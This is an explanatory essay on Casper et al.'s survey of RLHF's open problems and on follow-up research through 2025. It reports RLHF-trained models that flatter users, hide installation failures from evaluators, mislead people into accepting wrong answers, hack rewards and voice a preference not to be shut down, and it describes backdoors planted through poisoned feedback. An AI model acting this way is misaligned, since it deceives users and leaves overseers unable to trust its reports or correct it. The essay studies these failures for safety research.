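# Casper et al.'s "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF" (2023) as a research agenda

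## RLHF and its critics before July 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. People compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will favour, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. By mid-2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used RLHF to turn raw language models into chatbots. In July 2023, Casper, Davies and colleagues set out 23 problems with the method in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They separated problems that better RLHF could address from ones that no form of RLHF can fully solve, suggested safety work to go alongside it, and proposed what companies should disclose about their use of it.

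### The three steps

Researchers call the system being trained the "policy". For a chatbot, the policy is a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of web text to continue any text it receives. Casper and colleagues divide the rest of the process into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy.

To collect feedback, developers show evaluators sampled outputs from the model, usually in pairs, and each evaluator picks the better one. In the paper's notation, an example x receives feedback y = f(H, x, ε), where H is a person and ε is random noise. The formula represents evaluators as one person whose desires fit some reward function. Real projects employ many people who disagree, and the paper includes an appendix on the ways the formula misrepresents them.

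The reward model reads an output and returns a number, r(x), for how favourably a person would judge it. Developers adjust it to minimize

sum over all examples of loss(r(x), y) + regularizer

where the loss measures how badly the scores predicted the feedback and the regularizer discourages extreme solutions. For pairwise comparisons a common choice is a cross-entropy loss, usually with a logistic formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

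P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The loss on one comparison is then −ln of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the person actually picked.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that a person picks A about 73% of the time. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. If 73 people in 100 prefer A, training settles on a gap of about 1, and the gap is narrower when evaluators are more evenly split.

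The last step is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Write π₀(x) for the probability that the original model produces output x, and π(x) for the same probability in the model being tuned. The usual objective is to maximize

average, over outputs x from π, of r(x) − β ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

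The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The policy loses reward when it produces text that the original model would rarely have produced, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Developers need the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model optimized hard against it exploits its errors. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models often learn to output nonsense.

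The policy that maximizes the objective depends heavily on β. If the original model produces the two earlier answers, which scored 2 and 1, equally often, this policy gives the better answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. If the original model instead produced the better answer a tenth as often as the worse one, the policy would give the better answer only about 21% of the time at β = 1. The penalty therefore protects against a bad reward model, but it also preserves the original model's tendencies, including the bad ones.

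Developers usually repeat the loop. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data, so developers collect comparisons on the new outputs and refit the reward model.

### Why the method spread, and what it left unfixed

RLHF combined older ideas. Economists had long inferred people's goals from their choices, an approach called revealed preference theory, and machine-learning researchers borrowed it. The version that became standard dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and five co-authors published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their best-known demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 pieces of human feedback. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (2023) quotes the developers' comparison with a reward function they spent two hours writing by hand,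 which produced a less elegant flip.

That was the appeal. People can often recognise a good result that they could neither demonstrate nor define in code.

RLHF took longer to develop for language models. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls that a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. A team that Geoffrey Irving started at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After a follow-up paper, the method seemed ready for use in products, and some of the team began working on that. By July 2023, developers had used RLHF to train GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat.

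Casper and colleagues list deployed models that still misbehaved after RLHF. These models revealed private information, made up facts, favoured particular political ideologies, told users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy), and expressed a preference not to be shut down. People could also get round the safeguards with jailbreaks, which word a request so that the model drops its restrictions, and prompt injections, which plant instructions in text that the model will read. The list is evidence that RLHF failed to remove these behaviours, but not that it caused them. Models without RLHF can be sycophantic too, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much RLHF contributes.

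### The argument over Christiano's defence

Six months before the survey, people who worry about advanced AI were arguing about RLHF, mostly over whether developing it had done more harm than good. Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, published a defence of that work on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release.

Christiano defended RLHF as a first step towards alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano expected simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps prove unworkable, because people cannot easily judge the consequences of what a capable AI does, and an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, and so took no interest in these deeper problems. Those practical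 objections had to be dealt with first, since it is hard, Christiano wrote, to "productively work on more challenging alignment problems without first implementing basic solutions". Christiano's planned next steps included two methods that build directly on RLHF: debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems.

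In the longest exchange in the comments, one commenter estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI and credited most of the product's success to RLHF. Christiano disagreed about RLHF's role, because OpenAI already offered a model trained to imitate highly rated answers (text-davinci-002) and a related one trained with RLHF (text-davinci-003), and the difference between them seemed modest. Christiano argued that ChatGPT took off because it put a conversational assistant in front of far more people, most of whom had not noticed how good language models had become.

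Christiano and the commenter ended up closer on the size of the effect than they began. The commenter turned out to be counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2–5%. They differed more on how much ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed that the release had brought it forward by eight to sixteen weeks. Both guesses are about ChatGPT as a whole, and estimating RLHF's share would require knowing how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without RLHF.

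In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved aggressively towards users. An outside commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that leaving RLHF out made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter thought instead that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves the way Bing did. Neither comparison isolated the effect of RLHF, because the two OpenAI models may have differed in other ways too, and the Bing comparison relied on a guess about its training.

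The objection Christiano found most compelling was that the "basic solution" defence only works if the harder research follows reasonably soon. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most follow-up work did not go well even on GPT-3. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and worked on approaches suited to smaller models in the meantime. This objection seems to me independent of any dispute about ChatGPT's revenue, and it weakens the case for early work more than the $10 billion does.

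Other commenters thought RLHF was less safe than plain imitation of human text, because it turns a text predictor into a system that optimizes for approval. Christiano agreed that such a model might seek high ratings in harmful ways, but found the rest of the argument too vague to assess. Critics also cited a post as evidence that RLHF narrows the range of a model's outputs, but another commenter pointed out that the post's author had tested text-davinci-002, which was not trained with RLHF. The critics replied that models trained with RLHF show the same narrowing. Participants also disagreed about which training procedures counted as RLHF.

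### From Segerie's list to the survey

Segerie's post appeared on 29 January, four days after Christiano's. It covers the remaining technical gaps in RLHF, not the effect of RLHF research on the world. It begins with a "problem 0", which is that RLHF is confusing. Junior researchers, including Segerie, had taken it for a fairly good solution. The post then lists twenty numbered problems, mostly gathered from other people's posts and comments.

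| Group | Problems | Segerie's opinion at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable machine learning (1–3) | Ordinary failures; a drastic bias towards certain outputs (mode collapse); the need for a KL penalty | Ordinary failures are the most severe, but will probably disappear |
| Incentives from reinforcement learning (4–8) | More goal-directed models; self-preservation and sycophancy; deception; opaque reasoning; faster AI progress | Self-preservation, sycophancy and deception are potential issues; opaque reasoning is more speculative |
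| Human feedback (9–12) | Cost; fallible evaluators; reliance on a proxy; oversight that does not scale | Cost is manageable for now; feedback from AI models may help with the whole group |
| Superficial alignment (13–16) | Bad behaviour beneath the surface; danger early in training; no specification of what is wanted; easy reversal by anyone who holds the model's weights | Mostly low priority |
| Control of very capable systems (17–18) | Directing a system at a chosen goal; keeping it open to correction and shutdown | Little evidence of failure so far |
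| Generalization (19–20) | Situations unlike training; abilities that generalize further than alignment does | Both plausible, the second more sketchy |

The evidence for the entries is very uneven. For problem 4, Segerie retells Christiano's story about a model that OpenAI had rewarded for positive sentiment and that steered every prompt towards a wedding party. Segerie took this as weak evidence that training had shaped the model to get reward by any means necessary. A commenter, TurnTrout, replied that a fixation on weddings does not show this. Problem 9 depends on Segerie's own estimate that the feedback data for ChatGPT cost about $1 million. Another reader complained that the post did not systematically state each problem's severity, likelihood and supporting evidence.

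Casper and colleagues took this post into account when they designed their survey, and Segerie became a co-author. He later linked to the survey as "the polished version". Much of the polish was published evidence, since the survey covers more than 250 papers. Fallible evaluators, proxy rewards, sycophancy and mode collapse all reappear in it, but the two problems about controlling very capable systems have no entries of their own among the 23. The survey also has no separate entry for the speeding-up of AI progress, which had been a major topic in the thread under Christiano's post. In their discussion, Casper and colleagues quote Christiano's "basic solution" to support their warning against relying on RLHF alone.

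Stephen Casper of MIT and Xander Davies of Harvard were the central writers and organizers of the paper. Twenty-five others contributed to the writing and planning, and five acted as advisors: Erdem Bıyık, Anca Dragan, David Krueger, Dorsa Sadigh and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Two student groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, also helped. Of the 32 authors, 29 listed a university affiliation, and none listed a company that was selling a chatbot. The authors write that research and product teams already knew about many of RLHF's faults but had done little public work to set them out. They also argue that outsiders cannot judge progress on these faults unless companies disclose something about how they train their models.

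Casper and colleagues published the survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2023, and it was in the poster programme of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025. The Berkman Klein Center's biography, *Stephen Casper*, lists a finalist distinction for the journal's outstanding paper award but does not name the paper.

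## The 23 problems and how the paper sorted them

Casper and colleagues grouped the 23 problems by the stage of RLHF at which they arise and labelled each one tractable or fundamental. A problem counts as fundamental if fully overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Appendix B briefly explains each label, and the table uses the labels from that appendix.

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
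|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Choosing representative evaluators and getting good feedback from them; evaluators' harmful biases; evaluators who poison the data; simple mistakes; evaluators who see only part of the situation; biased data collection | People cannot judge hard tasks well; people can be misled; better data costs more; richer kinds of feedback take more effort |
| Reward model | Evaluating reward models is difficult and expensive | A reward function captures one person's values poorly; a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society; reward models misgeneralize even from correct labels; optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking |
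| Policy | Reinforcement learning is hard to do effectively; adversaries can exploit policies; the original model's biases carry over; outputs become less varied (mode collapse) | Policies can fail in deployment even after training on correct rewards; optimal reinforcement-learning agents tend to seek power |
| Joint training of reward model and policy | Each one shifts the data that the other depends on; efficiency is hard to balance against overfitting | None |

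In the appendix, Casper et al. classify 13 of the 23 problems as tractable and 10 as fundamental. The main text has 14 and 9 because they label the misgeneralization of reward models tractable there. In the appendix they label it fundamental but "marginal", on the grounds that a finite sample can never perfectly represent an unlimited range of situations.

### When evaluators get it wrong

The first problem the paper calls fundamental gets that label because human intelligence is limited. Once a system is capable enough, evaluators cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, even with full information and plenty of time, and the reward model learns their mistakes. Random mistakes would largely average out over many comparisons, but Casper and colleagues expect mistakes in judging superhuman systems to be systematic and very hard to model.

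Their main experimental evidence comes from an OpenAI paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of passages roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long, with no time limit. For some passages, another labeler had written a summary with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when they could see up to eight critiques written by a language model.

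Casper and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that evaluators miss over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, but people, not a model, wrote the summaries with the planted flaws. The task was also ordinary reading, far from superhuman, so the result does not show whether evaluators were unable to find the errors or were careless, and the survey lists carelessness as a tractable problem. The case for a firm limit on human judgement therefore rests more on extrapolation than on this experiment.

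The second fundamental problem is that people can be misled. A reward model learns what people approve of, so training rewards anything that raises approval, such as a confident tone or flattery, whether or not it makes the answer better. Evaluators who are wrong about 5% of answers would do little harm if the policy produced answers at random, but training on their approval pushes the policy towards the answers they get wrong.

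OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early demonstration, in which researchers used people's judgements of video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the evaluators. Casper and colleagues credit the experiment to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which had taken it from the 2017 work.

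Casper et al. classify the robot hand as a case of partial observability, which means that evaluators do not see everything that matters. They call this problem tractable because developers can show evaluators everything the policy observes, although presenting it clearly may be hard. OpenAI's fix supports this view. Its researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, and this dealt with the problem. But OpenAI also described the robot as tricking its evaluators, which Casper et al. list as a fundamental problem, and the lines did not remove the incentive to do that.

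Evaluators can also do harm on purpose. Some projects let them hold open-ended conversations with the model, and a malicious evaluator could use these to plant a backdoor by preferring harmful answers whenever a trigger phrase appears. The model would behave normally until somebody used the phrase. When the survey appeared, nobody knew how feasible this was against RLHF, but similar attacks using very few poisoned examples had worked on models trained to follow instructions.

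The proposed remedy is better selection of evaluators and better quality checks. There may be few people to vet. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers got about 80% of their data from roughly 20 prolific crowdworkers. They did not filter workers by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. Even an agreement check could miss a careful attacker, who would disagree with colleagues only when the trigger phrase came up.

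### Disagreement and lost information

The usual reward model treats all evaluators as one person, but the survey cites agreement rates of 63% to 77%, when guessing between two options would give 50%. The 63% is the average agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labelers who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that on one subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73%.

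These rates do not show how much of the disagreement is about values. Two evaluators would agree on 73% of comparisons if everybody wanted the same thing but picked the wrong answer 16% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes but 16% of people wanted the opposite. Error probably explains some of the disagreement, since in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreement fell to about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons. Differing values may also contribute. Casper and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh, both advisors on the survey, that found distinct clusters of feedback.

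Standard training treats disagreement among evaluators as noise, whatever its source, and the resulting model can favour the majority's answer much more strongly than the evaluators did. In the earlier example, 73% of evaluators preferred one answer, but with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) the policy gave that answer almost every time, so its behaviour barely reflected the preferences of the other 27%.

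Comparisons also discard information about how much better one answer is, even when evaluators all want the same thing. The survey illustrates this with two kinds of action. Evaluators always recognise that A is worth 1. B is worth 10, but they notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise score it 0. B's average score is therefore

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

which is four times A's. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, because each comparison records only which action looked better. A reward model fitted to these choices puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1 and an original model that picks A and B equally often, the trained policy would pick A about 98% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would only measure the 60–40 split more precisely.

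Numerical ratings would put B ahead, but people calibrate ratings poorly, differ in how they use the scale, and find rating harder than comparing. The survey lists this trade-off between rich and efficient feedback as fundamental. In this example, though, the obstacle is money, because a developer who can pay for ratings can still stay within RLHF.

### Optimizing an imperfect reward

Reward hacking can happen even when a reward model is wrong about only a few outputs. For example, a reward model might score ten thousand ordinary answers almost perfectly but give its highest score to a string of nonsense that no evaluator ever saw. Its average accuracy would look excellent, but reinforcement learning would push the policy towards the nonsense because it scores highest.

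Casper and colleagues support the "fundamental" label with three results. Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) showed that unhackable proxies, for which a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true reward, are very rare in complex environments. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved that, under mild conditions, we should expect reward hacking by default. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022) found that more capable agents were more likely to hack their rewards in a set of test environments. The last result is the most worrying for a safety method, because a reward model good enough for today's policy may not be good enough for a stronger one.

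The KL penalty and fresh comparisons can limit the damage, but they do not make the reward model correct. Even a reward model that predicted approval perfectly would reward answers that people wrongly approve of.

### How well the test holds up

Whether a problem counts as fundamental depends on how RLHF is defined. The survey's definition includes fitting a reward model, so it excludes direct preference optimization, which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization still learns from the same comparisons, including the ones that evaluators got wrong, so a developer who switches to it would face several of the same fundamental problems.

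A missing "not" makes the test harder to follow. In both the main text and Appendix B of the preprint, Casper et al. write that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF". The next sentence tells readers to avoid these problems by not using RLHF, or to compensate for them with other safety measures, which makes no sense if RLHF can fix them. Casper et al. write in the discussion section that RLHF cannot fully solve these problems, and Casper says the same in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

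The authors call the distinction soft, and describe five of the 23 cases as marginal. Their reasons in Appendix B are sometimes hard to reconcile with the labels:

- Simple mistakes are tractable, although people will never stop making them. The possibility of misleading people is fundamental because human fallibility "cannot fully be overcome". The real difference is that the policy is under pressure to exploit people's errors, which the authors mention only as an aggravating factor.
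- The expense of evaluating reward models is tractable, and the remedy is to pay for thorough evaluations. The expense of good feedback is fundamental, because good feedback takes more effort.
- Adversarial attacks are tractable, although the authors acknowledge that certified robustness against realistic attacks has so far been "intractable" in practice. They expect robust optimization techniques to help.
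- Disagreement in society is fundamental, but the authors add that it is a limitation of AI alignment in general and not of RLHF in particular.

The last entry fails the paper's own test, because people would still disagree if RLHF were replaced. The cost of good data fails it too, since any method that learns from people requires paying for their time. Power-seeking is a concern with reinforcement learning whether or not the rewards come from people.

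Much of the trouble with this sorting comes from using two standards. The paper calls a problem tractable if better methods would help, and fundamental if better methods could not remove it entirely. Most of the 23 problems can be reduced but few can be eliminated, so the label often depends on which standard the paper applied. The distinction works best for tasks that are hard to evaluate, misled evaluators and reward hacking, where the problem comes from using human approval as the target. For those three, developers have good reason to look for safeguards that do not depend on the same approval.

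### The proposed remedies

Some of the survey's proposals are ways to understand RLHF better. One is to analyse it as an assistance game, in which a person and an AI system both pursue the person's goals but only the person knows what they are. Asking the person a question is then one of the AI's possible actions, and researchers can study when it is worth asking. Another is to treat RLHF with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, where the original model supplies the prior and the reward model supplies the evidence. This separates choosing the target behaviour from choosing the algorithm to reach it. The survey also calls for research on worst-case behaviour, since RLHF seems to improve models on average but its effect on their worst outputs is unclear.

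Other proposals change parts of the method. For hard tasks, AI systems could help people give feedback, as in the experiment with planted flaws. "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF" expresses caution about this because people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10% of the time in one experiment and up to 46% in another, and someone still has to make sure that the AI giving the feedback is aligned. Evaluators could also judge separate parts of an answer, or each step of a solution, which gives more information per answer but costs more. Developers could model several groups of evaluators separately so that the majority doesn't always win. To reduce reward hacking, they could train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. They could also apply human feedback during pretraining, so that the model learns fewer unwanted behaviors, or replace reinforcement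 learning with supervised training on carefully chosen examples.

The remaining proposals add safeguards around RLHF: training against adversarial inputs, detecting unusual inputs, auditing models before release, and using interpretability research to examine how models reach decisions. "Open Problems" calls the overall strategy "defense in depth" and compares it to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that no hole goes all the way through.

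The strategy works only if the layers fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail together, the risk is still 10%, the same as with one safeguard. Even if a single cause defeats all ten in only 1% of cases, adding more safeguards with the same weakness cannot bring the total risk below 1%.

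Casper and colleagues expected that safeguards that fail in unrelated ways might be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods. Their discussion of reward models contains an example. Developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the policy's outputs. But the reward model also learned from people's judgements, so the evaluators can miss the same errors as the people who trained it.

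Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing. They judged RLHF vulnerable to five:

- extreme or sudden advances in AI capability;
- models that only pretend to be aligned, starting early in training;
- emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model behave badly in many other areas;
- tasks where judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
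- dangerous generalization from alignment training.

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, share the last four weaknesses with RLHF. They differ on the first. RLHF fails once a system is too capable for people to judge, whereas these two techniques could fail after a sudden jump in capability, because the older model giving the feedback may be much too weak to judge the newer one. Both are also open to collusion between AI systems. Combining them with RLHF would therefore add little protection. Debate and representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, are a more promising pair. If developers can make them work together, they cover every failure on the list except dangerous generalization.

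Dung and Mai reached these verdicts mostly by argument and call them highly exploratory. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which include some of the outside checks that the survey recommends. Their analysis gives good reason to doubt that more feedback-based training will protect against the failures of such training, but it is much weaker evidence about audits or monitoring.

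### Finding a project in the list

The authors announced the survey on the forum LessWrong in a post titled *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. One reader predicted that the survey would prompt new research because it listed discrete problems that people could work on. This fairly describes its main strength. A newcomer can pick a problem, see which stage of training it affects, and find earlier literature and some candidate remedies.

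The paper's best openings for research are often in passing remarks. Casper and colleagues say there had been no public research on how the wording of evaluators' instructions affects the result. They did not know which choices in policy training matter most for judging a reward model accurately, and they thought feedback on parts of answers needed more study. Each of these questions is narrower than the problem it appears under and closer to an experiment.

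Casper et al. do not say which of the 23 problems matter most, which ones a small team could make progress on, what to try first, or what would count as success. Segerie's earlier list had at least offered opinions on severity. The "tractable" and "fundamental" labels are a poor substitute for this guidance. Adversarial attacks are labeled "tractable" even though years of work had failed to solve them, and disagreement among evaluators is labeled "fundamental" even though anyone with a few evaluators can study it.

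A student who chose the question about instructions would have to design most of the project. A reasonable start would be to give two groups of evaluators the same pairs of answers but different instructions, fit a reward model to each group's choices, and count how often the two models rank new pairs differently. The student would also need two groups with identical instructions, to measure how much the reward models differ by chance, and would have to decide in advance how large an effect would be worth acting on.

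## What became of the problems, 2023 to 2026

Some of the first researchers to follow up on the 23 problems had helped to write the list.

### Early work by the survey's authors

The survey had left open whether a malicious evaluator could plant a backdoor through RLHF. Javier Rando, who co-wrote the survey, and Florian Tramèr showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) that this was possible but surprisingly hard. A little false feedback corrupted the reward model, but the effect often faded during the reinforcement learning that followed. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the feedback for the backdoor to last through both stages, although less was enough in some variants. The poisoned reward models did as well as clean ones on ordinary test data, so routine checks would miss the attack.

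One person could supply close to 5% of the data. In 2022, about 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of about 4% each. Developers can cap each worker's share, and Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompts and another rank the answers.

Anand Siththaranjan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who also co-wrote the survey, worked with Laidlaw on disagreement among evaluators. Their paper, *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model, such as the evaluator's income or the instructions they were following. It proves that, given unlimited comparisons of random pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

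Under Borda count, the answer most evaluators prefer can lose, contrary to Casper and colleagues' statement that the majority wins when preferences differ. Suppose three of five evaluators rank three answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most evaluators prefer A. Evaluators can also gain by lying about their preferences. If the three who prefer A pretended to like C more than B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

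Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover which answer has the higher average value from comparisons alone, however many it gets. They then looked at a case where hidden context does damage. In Anthropic's public feedback data, evaluators judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The researchers gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each model preferred the harmful one:

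- 3.7% of the time after training on the harmlessness data alone;
- 52.4% after training on the helpfulness data alone;
- 25.1% after training on both.

Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of that range lowered the figure for the combined data to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the low end, because ranking by average score with the same model gave 32.1%, worse than the standard model. All these figures are for reward models, and a chatbot trained with these models might behave differently.

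*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, February 2024) presented a theory of what happens when evaluators see only part of an AI system's work. Anca Dragan, an advisor on the survey, co-wrote it. In one example, an AI assistant is asked to install software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log is empty, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

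Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. An evaluator who suspects a hidden failure behind 10% of empty logs values an empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. That is much better than the −5 for a visible failure, so training rewards the assistant for hiding its failures. Hiding them stops increasing the reward only when the evaluator suspects a hidden failure behind more than about 83% of empty logs.

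Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this for cases where the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If the policy that looks best is not actually the best, it must make evaluators overrate its work more than the best policy would, sacrifice real performance to avoid being underrated, or do both. For instance, it might avoid being underrated by filling the log with detail that the user does not want.

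The researchers also asked whether RLHF would work if developers knew exactly what evaluators saw and believed. They tested a version with this knowledge in four simulated settings where standard RLHF failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because the feedback lacked the necessary information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the user minds errors being hidden.

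### An experiment on real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human participants to test whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to convince people that wrong answers are right, even when nobody is trying to make it deceptive. None of the nine researchers had worked on the survey, which they cite as background.

In a reading comprehension task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), a question and two possible answers, and had to pick one answer and argue for it. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model with each of two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots.

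The other task was to write Python programs for problems that came with 34 tests on average. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the set. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

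The researchers hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students, and they had three minutes per answer. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program, and could run the code and write tests. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

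| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

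The models' actual correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares them on the same questions. With the first reward, the readers ended up doing worse than chance.

Ninety percent of the students made more errors on programs from the trained model, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort was not the cause. The trained reading model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers, whereas the original's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so the students relied on tests instead of reading it. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.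 The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was easier to read and had an error that was easy to find.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximize actual correctness. These models got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, since reinforcement learning with a better reward did not have the same effect.

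The time limit weakens the evidence from the reading experiment. At 250 words a minute, the passage alone takes about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to skim, and people with an hour might have caught many of the errors. The programming result is stronger because the students could run the code. Both experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024.

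The researchers also tried to catch the wrong programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

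According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The diagnosis is tentative because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

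OpenAI's checks before launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

Casper and colleagues had warned that developers who use approval both to train and to evaluate a model will miss the same errors at both stages. The trial with users is a clear example, since it measured how much people liked a model that OpenAI had trained partly on users' ratings. Casper and colleagues had also predicted that cost would push companies to collect feedback from their own users, and that this could bias the data.

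### Training moves away from RLHF

OpenAI's mixture of signals is already some distance from the single reward model in the survey's picture of RLHF. Three other methods go further.

Direct preference optimization does without the reward model. The policy that maximizes the usual RLHF objective has a known formula: the probability of each answer is proportional to π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β). Rearranging this gives the reward that any policy implies:

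r(x) = β ln(π(x) / π₀(x)) + constant

The constant is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when developers compare them. Developers can replace the reward model's score in the comparison formula with this expression, then adjust the policy directly until it predicts the evaluators' choices.

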